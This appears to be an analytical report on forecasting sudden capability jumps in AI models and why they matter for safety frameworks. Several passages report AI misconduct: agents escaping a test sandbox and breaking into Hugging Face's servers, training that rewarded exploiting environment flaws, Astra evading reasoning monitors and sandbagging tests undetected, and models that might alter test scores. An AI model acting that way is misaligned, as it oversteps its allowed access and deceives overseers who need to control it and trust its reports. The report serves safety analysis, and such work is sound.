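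In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose the chance $p$ of getting one step right rises smoothly as models grow, and a test gives credit only if all $L$ steps are right. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{score} \approx p^{L}.$$

For an answer of 20 steps, this gives:

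| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be correct, and errors are independent. Raising per-step accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent halves the error rate but adds only 11 percentage points to the task score, while raising it from 95 to 99 per cent adds 46. Someone who looked only at the task score would see an ability appear suddenly, even though the per-step error rate falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't really independent, but the curves they get under this assumption look much like the published ones.

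Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether the scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden rise became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, the small models scored above chance. A small test can miss this kind of ability. On a test of 50 questions that each take 20 steps, a model with 80 per cent accuracy per step would score zero more than half the time, the same as a model that can't do the task. The researchers then reviewed the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. They also produced apparently emergent abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

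Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss improved while the scores were still flat. But knowing this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Wei later replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks, people want the strict score. If you ask for 15 + 23, you want 38, and partial credit for 37 makes no sense. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares sudden jumps in such scores to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. Many real tasks are like a row of these hurdles, because one wrong step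 in a long chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it.

I take this reply to be decisive for dangerous capabilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and errors were independent, those results would correspond to 98.4 and 96.3 per cent accuracy per step. A difference of about two points per step, which few people would find alarming, would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

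Under the artefact explanation, forecasters can predict the accuracy per step and use it to calculate the accuracy for the whole answer. But small errors grow in the calculation. A forecast of 93 to 97 per cent per step becomes 23 to 54 per cent for a 20-step answer. Forecasters also have to know what the steps are, and Windows on Theory notes that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before someone has solved it. An attacker may also find a route with fewer steps, or learn to recover from mistakes. In the table above, a model with 90 per cent accuracy per step would go from 12 to 36 per cent for the whole answer if it learned to repair half its errors.

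Finer scoring does not always remove the sudden rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) tracked checkpoints' performance on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell below a certain value and then improved, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities). *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found this pattern on MMLU under a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that nobody yet knows how to tell which sudden changes in behaviour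 reflect a real change inside the model.

A developer can forecast both a fine-grained measure and the all-or-nothing score. If only the all-or-nothing score exceeds its predicted range, the error is probably in how the forecast converted the fine-grained measure into that score. If both exceed their ranges, the model has probably learned something the forecast didn't predict.

### Sudden changes within a training run

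The emergence debate is mostly about finished models of different sizes, while a developer monitoring a run compares checkpoints of one model. Sudden changes also happen between checkpoints, and the best-studied one involves *induction heads*. These are components that help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its input. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head uses what followed the first A B to predict C. It relies on a simpler component, a previous-token head, which records the token that came before each token.

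*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training. According to Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the team analysed 34 models, and every one with more than one layer went through this change after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Barez and colleagues also describe evidence of cause and effect. When Olsson's team built the previous-token step directly into the model's design, one-layer models acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

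The formation of induction heads leaves a visible bump in the training loss, which is unusual. Loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that learning a skill such as arithmetic would barely show on the curve. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change. Checkpoints can also miss one. The K2 software saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps, or 8.5 billion tokens. If K2's induction heads formed after the same amount of text as in the 2022 models, they finished forming before the first checkpoint, though K2's much larger batches may have delayed them.

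Today, the formation of induction heads would not count as an unexpected jump, however abrupt it is, because researchers know roughly when to expect it. It is also less abrupt inside the model than the change in accuracy suggests. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues trained a small model whose accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, then rose sharply to 99.99 per cent as its induction circuits formed. According to Barez and colleagues, many of the individual heads developed gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

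In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of algorithmic problems. The networks quickly memorised the training examples but stayed at chance on new ones, sometimes for a very long time, before jumping to perfect accuracy. This delayed jump is called grokking. Training loss would not have warned a developer about it, because the loss was already low. Later researchers analysed networks that had learned modular arithmetic and found that the circuit for the general solution had been growing throughout the plateau. But grokking happens almost exclusively in closed problems like these, Barez and colleagues note, and the standard experiments differ from language-model training in the amount of data and the number of passes over it. The experiments show that a network can make progress while its score stays flat, but not how often this happens in a frontier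 run.

Chance also affects whether a jump appears. Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes details such as the model's initial parameters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds at each size, using numbers of up to 35 digits, and then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. Performance rose smoothly from size to size with some seeds and jumped with others. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, so what looked like a threshold in a single series of models was partly due to chance. There was a real minimum size, at three layers or a width of two heads, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

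Zhao and colleagues then tested a more realistic language model, a Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it at random 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most copies scored near zero on MMLU. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them scored around chance or better. The split remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, so strict scoring didn't cause it. The groups differed largely in whether a copy had learned the modest skill of answering in the multiple-choice format at all.

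Suppose that 30 per cent of runs would learn a skill and score 80, while the rest would score 5. The average is 27.5, but a forecast of 20 to 35 would be wrong for every run. An accurate forecast would give two ranges and the odds of each. However, a frontier developer trains its largest model only once, so it can't see how other runs would have turned out. It is unclear how much runs vary at that scale. Barez and colleagues cite work in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages whatever the seed, though a few runs differed substantially.

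### Forecasting a sudden change

If a model's score on a task is at chance, its past scores give a forecaster nothing to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues found a way to get some information anyway. When they fine-tuned weak models on a task, the models rose above chance at a higher loss, that is, earlier in training, than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved the point earlier still. They described performance with a line that is flat and then bends upward,

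$$\text{performance} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B,$$

where $L$ is the pre-training loss, $B$ is roughly chance level, $A$ is the slope after the bend and $E$ is the loss at which the bend occurs. They then fitted how $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$,

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

and extended that curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of the loss at which a model will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

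To test this, they fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method could predict. It could predict across a 4.3-fold increase in compute on MMLU and a 3.9-fold increase on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9-fold and 2.3-fold increases on the other two tasks. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores across about a thousandfold increase, but for problems the small models could sometimes solve.

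The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous, because it allows a large error in model size. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss would correspond to a factor of two or three in model size, though most of their errors were well below 0.1. Nobody has trained the model that would test the APPS prediction.

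The method has fairly serious limits for safety work. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend, and they warn that the method may help less with agents that must combine many skills. A developer would also need training examples of the dangerous task. The method predicts when a model will start to do better than chance, but a developer usually wants to know how good the model will be after that.

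Instead of comparing models, researchers can look for warning signs inside a single run. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism and then search old checkpoints for its beginnings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to find the warning signs before the behaviour changed. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, and its experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

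Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and tried to predict when each would form induction heads. The warning sign was the previous-token head, which induction heads depend on. The induction ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, depending on the seed. The previous-token head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 per cent of the training before the ability appeared. The models crossed the threshold in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected the change as it was happening.

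Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. These models are the strongest part of the design, since a warning that always sounds would also come before every real event. The simple rule gave no false alarms on the first set of them. Howe then built a "trap" language in which the previous-token head was useful for another reason, and the same rule gave false alarms on all 10 models that could not form induction heads. A combined rule, which also required an early sign in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms on any of the 33 models that could not acquire the ability, including those 10. With only 33 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

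In three tests, Howe chose a forecasting rule and then applied it unchanged to new models trained in a different way. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in 10 of 10, 9 of 10 and 5 of 5 cases. The third test used a revised rule, because the original had failed when halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the warning time. The revised rule puts the ability's appearance at about 1.19 times the training step of the warning.

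That work is careful, but it covers only one ability, whose precursor other researchers had already found. As Howe says, nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous capabilities, and a frontier company doesn't have a collection of large models that it deliberately prevented from learning those capabilities. Even a perfect rule of this kind would predict only when an ability arrives, so a developer would still need a separate forecast of the model's score to recognise a jump.

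### The results of 2026

Three records from 2026 seem to support different conclusions about whether AI capability has jumped. The most dramatic is ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. By 3 September, less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard software.

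GPT-6 Astra's score was an enormous jump compared with a forecast that extended the near-zero scores of March. But the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.16 per cent for that model on 24 July. A straight line through the March and July scores leads to about 40 per cent in early September, which would make GPT-6 Astra's result a large surprise. An S-shaped curve through the same two scores leads to between 60 and 68 per cent, depending on the exact day in March, which would make the result no surprise at all. It is easy to choose the right curve in hindsight, and two scores from another company's models are weak evidence for any forecast. Still, the two curves show that the size of the rise is not enough to tell whether it was unexpected. Whether the score was a jump for OpenAI depends on what OpenAI had predicted for its own model.

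The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, stayed close to its trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, put the pace at about 15 points a year. At that pace, GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would be followed by a score of about 166 thirteen months later. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the new model 167, which is too close to the trend to count as a jump. The two records are compatible, since a general capability index can rise steadily while one hard test passes through the steep part of its curve. The trend was itself steep by historical standards, though, and METR's finding of an acceleration at Anthropic drew on unreleased models that a public index can't include.

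AISI's cyber results come closest to a jump in the sense used here, because AISI had estimated a trend before the models arrived. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At those rates, the length would grow by about 30 or 56 per cent over the following three months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether this is the start of a new, faster trend. The results were a jump relative to AISI's expectations for the field, but Anthropic and OpenAI may each have forecast their own model's results correctly.

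Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was the first to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete. The later checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security. That result is consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and a checkpoint with a true rate of 10 per cent would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time. The model may therefore have improved a lot between the two checkpoints, or only a little. Calling it a jump would require many more attempts with both checkpoints and a forecast that Anthropic had written down before the later one was tested.

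## Why an unexpected jump matters for safety

A developer that finds an unexpected jump has learned that its forecast was wrong. This matters for safety only if something depended on the forecast, and the argument that it did has five premises:

1. Developers build safeguards and security for the capability they expect.
2. Strengthening these protections takes weeks or months, so a surprise removes time to prepare.
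3. A model can do harm before release, through theft, internal use or its own actions during training and testing.
4. A large forecast error shows that the developer misunderstands the model, so its other safety estimates deserve less trust.
5. Stopping early costs less than responding late.

Events in 2026 support the claims about preparation time and harm before release. The claim about trust is more speculative, and the claim about costs depends on how often the alarm is false.

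### 1. Developers build safeguards for the capability they expect

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, software that blocks misuse, and security around the model's parameters. Stronger safeguards cost more and inconvenience users more, so developers match them to the danger they think a model poses. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, for example, sets stricter requirements for models with Critical cyber capability than for those at the High level below it. If a model is more capable than its developer believes, it will have safeguards meant for a weaker one.

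Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call this the unexpected capabilities problem. A general-purpose model could have more abilities than anyone can test, and a particular ability can improve suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly, so a developer may not know every harm its safeguards must prevent. Part of their evidence was the disputed emergent abilities, but their argument depends only on a sudden rise in the model's ability to complete tasks.

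Outside forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well new models would perform. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla scored higher than forecast on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 later scored well above the forecasts too. But those forecasts covered the whole field, and a developer knows far more about its own next model.

Developers can plan for the worst case so that they are ready even if a model is more capable than they predicted. In December 2025, OpenAI expected cyber capabilities to keep rising quickly, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

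OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the monitoring the company introduced in the summer of 2026 adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it watches. OpenAI also warned users that its checks on a new model might pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A company is unlikely to accept these burdens for every model just in case one is dangerous, so it has to forecast which worst case to prepare for. In December 2025, OpenAI named High as that level, but eight months later it had a model that might be Critical.

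### 2. A surprise removes time to prepare

Let $b$ be the distance between a model's measured capability and the level at which it becomes dangerous, $g$ the gain per month, and $T$ the number of months needed to strengthen the safeguards. If an unexpected jump adds $j$ points, the developer will be ready in time only if

$$\frac{b-j}{g} \ge T.$$

Suppose a model is 6 points below the dangerous level, capability rises by 1 point a month, and better safeguards take three months to develop. Without a jump, the developer would have three months to spare. After a jump of 4 points, the model would reach the dangerous level in two months, a month before the safeguards were ready. Because the model would still be below that level right after the jump, a test only for dangerous capability would raise no concern. A developer should therefore respond when a model is far stronger than forecast, even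 if it is not yet dangerous.

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model gives some idea of $T$. On 9 July 2026, the company rated its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Four weeks later, on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited internal evaluations "over the past few days" and experts' assessments as evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

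OpenAI's public statements don't show whether this jump was unexpected. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI didn't mention a forecast of Astra's cyber ability. Scores on capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking problems, had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and OpenAI had said it expected upcoming models to continue on this trajectory. But that trend doesn't show when a model will reach Critical. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had written down a predicted range for Astra before training, or whether the August results fell inside it.

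It's also unclear when Astra acquired the ability. It may have improved abruptly just before the August tests, or it may have had the ability for weeks before anyone ran a test hard enough to show it. In the second case, the testing failed, and a better forecast would have helped only if it led the developer to run the hard tests sooner.

The timing shows that OpenAI was not fully prepared. On 7 August it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, so some of that work must have been running under controls it now considered inadequate. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Either OpenAI had forecast Critical capability but hadn't finished preparing for it, or it discovered the capability when the model was already in use.

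The time needed is probably longer than those 27 days, because OpenAI had a head start. A security incident in July had already forced it to rebuild its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, telling the Black Hat conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" in the week of the Astra announcement.

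If OpenAI did expect Critical capability, Astra illustrates the serious objection that predictable growth crosses dangerous thresholds too. In the invented case above, a model with no jump still becomes dangerous after six months. A developer that predicts this perfectly and does nothing is worse off than one that is surprised and stops. On this view, developers should watch the distance to the threshold and worry less about surprise.

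The objection shows that a developer can't substitute a forecast for a threshold, which defines what it has to prepare for. But the developer also needs a forecast to estimate when the model will reach the threshold, because that depends on how fast the model is improving as well as how far it has to go. An unexpected jump is evidence that the developer's estimate of that speed is wrong.

Others expect progress to be too gradual for large surprises. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have AI that is merely very powerful. Some might conclude, though Christiano did not, that ordinary testing would be enough, because if each model is only a little better than the last, tests of the last one are a good guide to the next. Public data offer some support, since Epoch's index of general capability has stayed close to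 its trend.

However, progress that is gradual over a year can still look abrupt between two tests. The rise from 27 to 76 per cent on hacking exercises took three months. A developer that tested only finished models could see a 49-point jump even if the ability had grown steadily. Gradual progress therefore protects developers that test often. It also makes forecasts more accurate, so if Christiano is right, monitoring against a forecast should produce few alarms, and each one will deserve attention.

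### 3. A model can do harm before release

Anderljung and colleagues point out that well-resourced attackers have reason to steal the most capable models and can do so before deployment. An attacker who copies the parameters can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. A company that underestimates a model is likely to guard it less well, and it can't recall a stolen copy after discovering the mistake. OpenAI added encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

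Employees can misuse a model as well. Researchers often test versions without the refusals trained into public models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the worry that an insider could use such a version for a large cyberattack, or get a model to send its own parameters to a foreign government. No one has reported either happening.

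AI models have already caused harm through their own actions, without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment for a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into other outside systems and part of OpenAI's own network. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the main driver was an unreleased research model. OpenAI said the agents had been trying to complete their evaluations.

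The incident is much weaker evidence that a capability surprise was the cause. The warning signs Axios reports were about behaviour, not test scores. In late May, staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Comparing test scores with a forecast might have missed all of this. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings, which is one likely cause that a capability forecast would not have covered.

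Even so, underestimating the models seems to have contributed. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after testing its production safeguards again, the company came to believe they would have prevented the intrusion. The models therefore had weaker safeguards during the test than they would have had in public use. When testers measure dangerous abilities, they remove a model's restraints to see everything it can do, so the test environment has to contain it. They need a good idea of the model's strength before they can build an adequate environment.

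Another objection is that monitoring during training misses many abilities because they appear only later. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways to improve a model after training, including fine-tuning, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and tools such as search engines. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the gains after training can be.

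Developers can reduce this problem by testing checkpoints with good tools and ample compute, and by forecasting the results under the same conditions. These tests and forecasts only account for techniques that already exist, so developers have to keep testing after release and make a new forecast when they add a major tool. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still restrict access when a later test reveals a dangerous capability. The developer can't do this once the parameters are public or stolen, which makes underestimating a model before release more serious.

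### 4. A forecast error casts doubt on other safety estimates

A decision to continue training depends on several judgements that are hard to check. The developer has to believe that its tests brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards will withstand attack, and that the model behaves well even when it doesn't detect a test. A capability forecast is easier to check, because the result is known within weeks. If the same team gets the forecast badly wrong, its other judgements look less reliable.

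How much less depends on how often a competent team would make the same error. Suppose an outsider is 80 per cent confident that a developer understands its model. A developer that does will see a result above its forecast range 5 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't will see it 40 per cent of the time. After such a result, the outsider's confidence should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

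Researchers often can't predict test scores well, even when they understand the model about as well as anyone does. If scores exceeded competent developers' forecast ranges 30 per cent of the time, one such miss would lower confidence that a developer understands its model only from 80 to 75 per cent. A bad forecast is therefore strong evidence of misunderstanding only on tests that good forecasters usually predict well. A developer needs a record of past forecasts to identify those tests.

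The error also has to be relevant to the safeguard in question. A surprisingly good score in hacking bears directly on whether the test environment will contain the model, but one in mathematics is weak evidence of whether the model will refuse to help with a weapon.

Astra shows how new abilities can undermine an existing safeguard. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but it found that Astra could control this reasoning better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. An estimate of the monitors' reliability based on GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have been too optimistic. OpenAI obtained these results mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra respected safety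 restrictions more reliably than its predecessor did, so an outdated safety estimate can also be too pessimistic.

A model that deliberately does badly on a test could score within its forecast range even if its abilities are well above that range. So although an unexpectedly high score is a reason for concern, an expected score doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

### 5. Stopping early costs less than responding late

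The July intrusion allows a rough comparison between stopping early and recovering afterwards. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation after the alert on 27 June, it would have lost some test results and perhaps several days of work. After the intrusion, it paused some training for two weeks, delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, and rebuilt parts of its research systems. OpenAI says the new security requirements "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Hugging Face and the other affected companies also had costs.

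This comparison is made with hindsight. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but its staff presumably see many false alarms, and Axios doesn't report how many. Stopping for every alert might have done more harm than the intrusion did.

Comparing test results with a forecast can also produce false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on each of 12 checkpoints, and noise alone gives each result a 2.5 per cent chance of looking like a jump. The developer should expect six false alarms during the run. If each led to a week's pause, the run would take six weeks longer, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

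The developer can avoid most of this disruption by repeating the test before taking stronger action, while training continues. If the repeat has the same chance of error and the two errors are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls from 6 to 0.15. If the forecast itself was poor, the unexpected result will persist when the test is repeated, and the developer will have to find out why.

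For an alarm that persists, pausing is worthwhile when

$$q \times H > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the alarm reflects a real danger, $H$ is the cost that a pause would avoid if it does, and $c$ is the cost of the pause. If one alarm in twenty is real, a pause has to avoid more than twenty times its own cost. That may well hold for a model that could attack critical systems, but probably not for one that did unexpectedly well on a history exam. The best case for stopping early is therefore limited to tests of dangerous abilities.

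Competition complicates the decision to pause, because the developer bears the losses while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training. Axios reports that the company argued the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. This is a serious reason to doubt that a company should stop for a year on its own, but a much weaker reason to skip a few days of finding out why a score was higher than predicted. OpenAI's delays in August lasted weeks, and it still released Astra in early September.

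### Faster progress through automated research

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, and if this makes progress faster, developers will have less time to react. In the formula above, a higher $g$ shortens the time available even if there is no jump. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, nearly twice the earlier one, a warning that once came three months ahead would come about seven weeks ahead, or between five and nine given the uncertainty in the estimate. (This assumes that dangerous abilities speed up as much as general ones, which METR's estimate doesn't show.)

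The evidence people cite most often is companies' figures on AI-written code, but these measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster research goes. Transformer reports that Anthropic has said Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and that OpenAI has said it increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Even if AI instantly did all the coding for a research team that had spent 40 per cent of its time on it, the team would work at most 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to do everything else. METR's estimate is better evidence because it measures how capable the resulting models are, and METR attributed most of the speedup to AI help.

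There is also evidence against a large acceleration across the field. On 9 July, OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models had reached the High level for AI self-improvement. Epoch's index is further evidence against one. A single company could still have sped up recently, because the index covers only released models and OpenAI's rating doesn't cover Anthropic. The evidence so far is clearer for an acceleration at Anthropic than at its competitors.

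AI could also shorten the time needed to prepare. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the time needed to strengthen safeguards fell as fast as capability rose, developers would be no worse prepared than before. But some of that time is spent waiting for outside testers and human decisions, which AI can't speed up as easily as it can write code.

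Automation could also make the tests less trustworthy. Transformer describes how a model that writes research code could alter a few numbers or hide an inconvenient result, possibly as a side effect of following its instructions too aggressively. In ordinary research, such changes would be hard to notice. If the model altered a checkpoint's test score, the developer could miss the jump it was looking for. A company that lets models write its testing software therefore needs people to repeat some of the tests independently, which uses up part of the time automation saved.

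## What developers have committed to

OpenAI has at various times promised three of the four parts of monitoring against predicted capability: testing during training, forecasting, and acting on a forecast. It has not promised the fourth, comparing a checkpoint's results with the forecast, in any of its three framework texts. It has also loosened its promise to test during training.

OpenAI's first frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it and kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published that document on 28 May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, so version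 2 continues to apply.

| OpenAI text | Test during training | Forecast | Compare results with the forecast | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, 18 December 2023 | Yes, including at every doubling of effective compute | Yes, feeding a monthly report | No | Stop training if a model reaches, or is forecast to reach, Critical risk without enough mitigation |
| Version 2, 15 April 2025 | One chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it | Assumed, with no schedule | No, but an unexpectedly large gain brings an updated model under the framework | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
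| Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Optional | None described | No | Withhold a model from deployment while its risk is above the acceptable level |

### Tests at intervals

The first frameworks tied testing to compute. Anthropic released the first one, written with help from METR (then called ARC Evals), in September 2023. A few days later, METR outlined what such a framework should contain. OpenAI released a beta version of its own framework that December, with a similar structure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

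In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities at every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI committed to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind described testing at every sixfold rise in effective compute as an aim rather than a commitment.

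If effective compute rises by a factor $F$ and the developer tests at every $k$-fold rise, the number of tests is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln F}{\ln k} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, because the developer also tests the finished model.

| Interval | First adopted by | Tests for a tenfold rise | Tests for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | OpenAI | 4 | 7 |
| 4x | Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
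| 6x | Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 |

Tests set at fixed multiples of effective compute get further apart in time as a run goes on. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady rate and ends at 100 times the effective compute of the last model tested. A developer that tests at every doubling will do so on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. One that tests at every fourfold rise will do so on days 4, 16 and 64. If both also test at the end, the shorter interval nearly doubles the number of tests, but both developers still go 36 days without one after day 64. At sixfold intervals, the last test before the end is on day 36, which leaves 64 days of training without a test.

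A rule that schedules tests only by compute puts most of them early in a run, when the model is weakest, and leaves the longest gap at the end, when an unexpected jump in capability would do the most damage. A developer could easily fix this by also limiting the number of days between tests.

A *safety buffer* is supposed to cover the gap between tests. The developer sets its tests to raise a warning while the model is still some way below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind gave this reason for its buffer in 2024, and Anthropic's first policy had one too. Let $b$ be the size of the buffer, measured as the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous divided by the effective compute at which the test first raises a warning. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, and the developer doesn't test again until compute has risen $k$-fold. The distance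 left is then

$$\text{remaining margin} = \frac{b}{k}.$$

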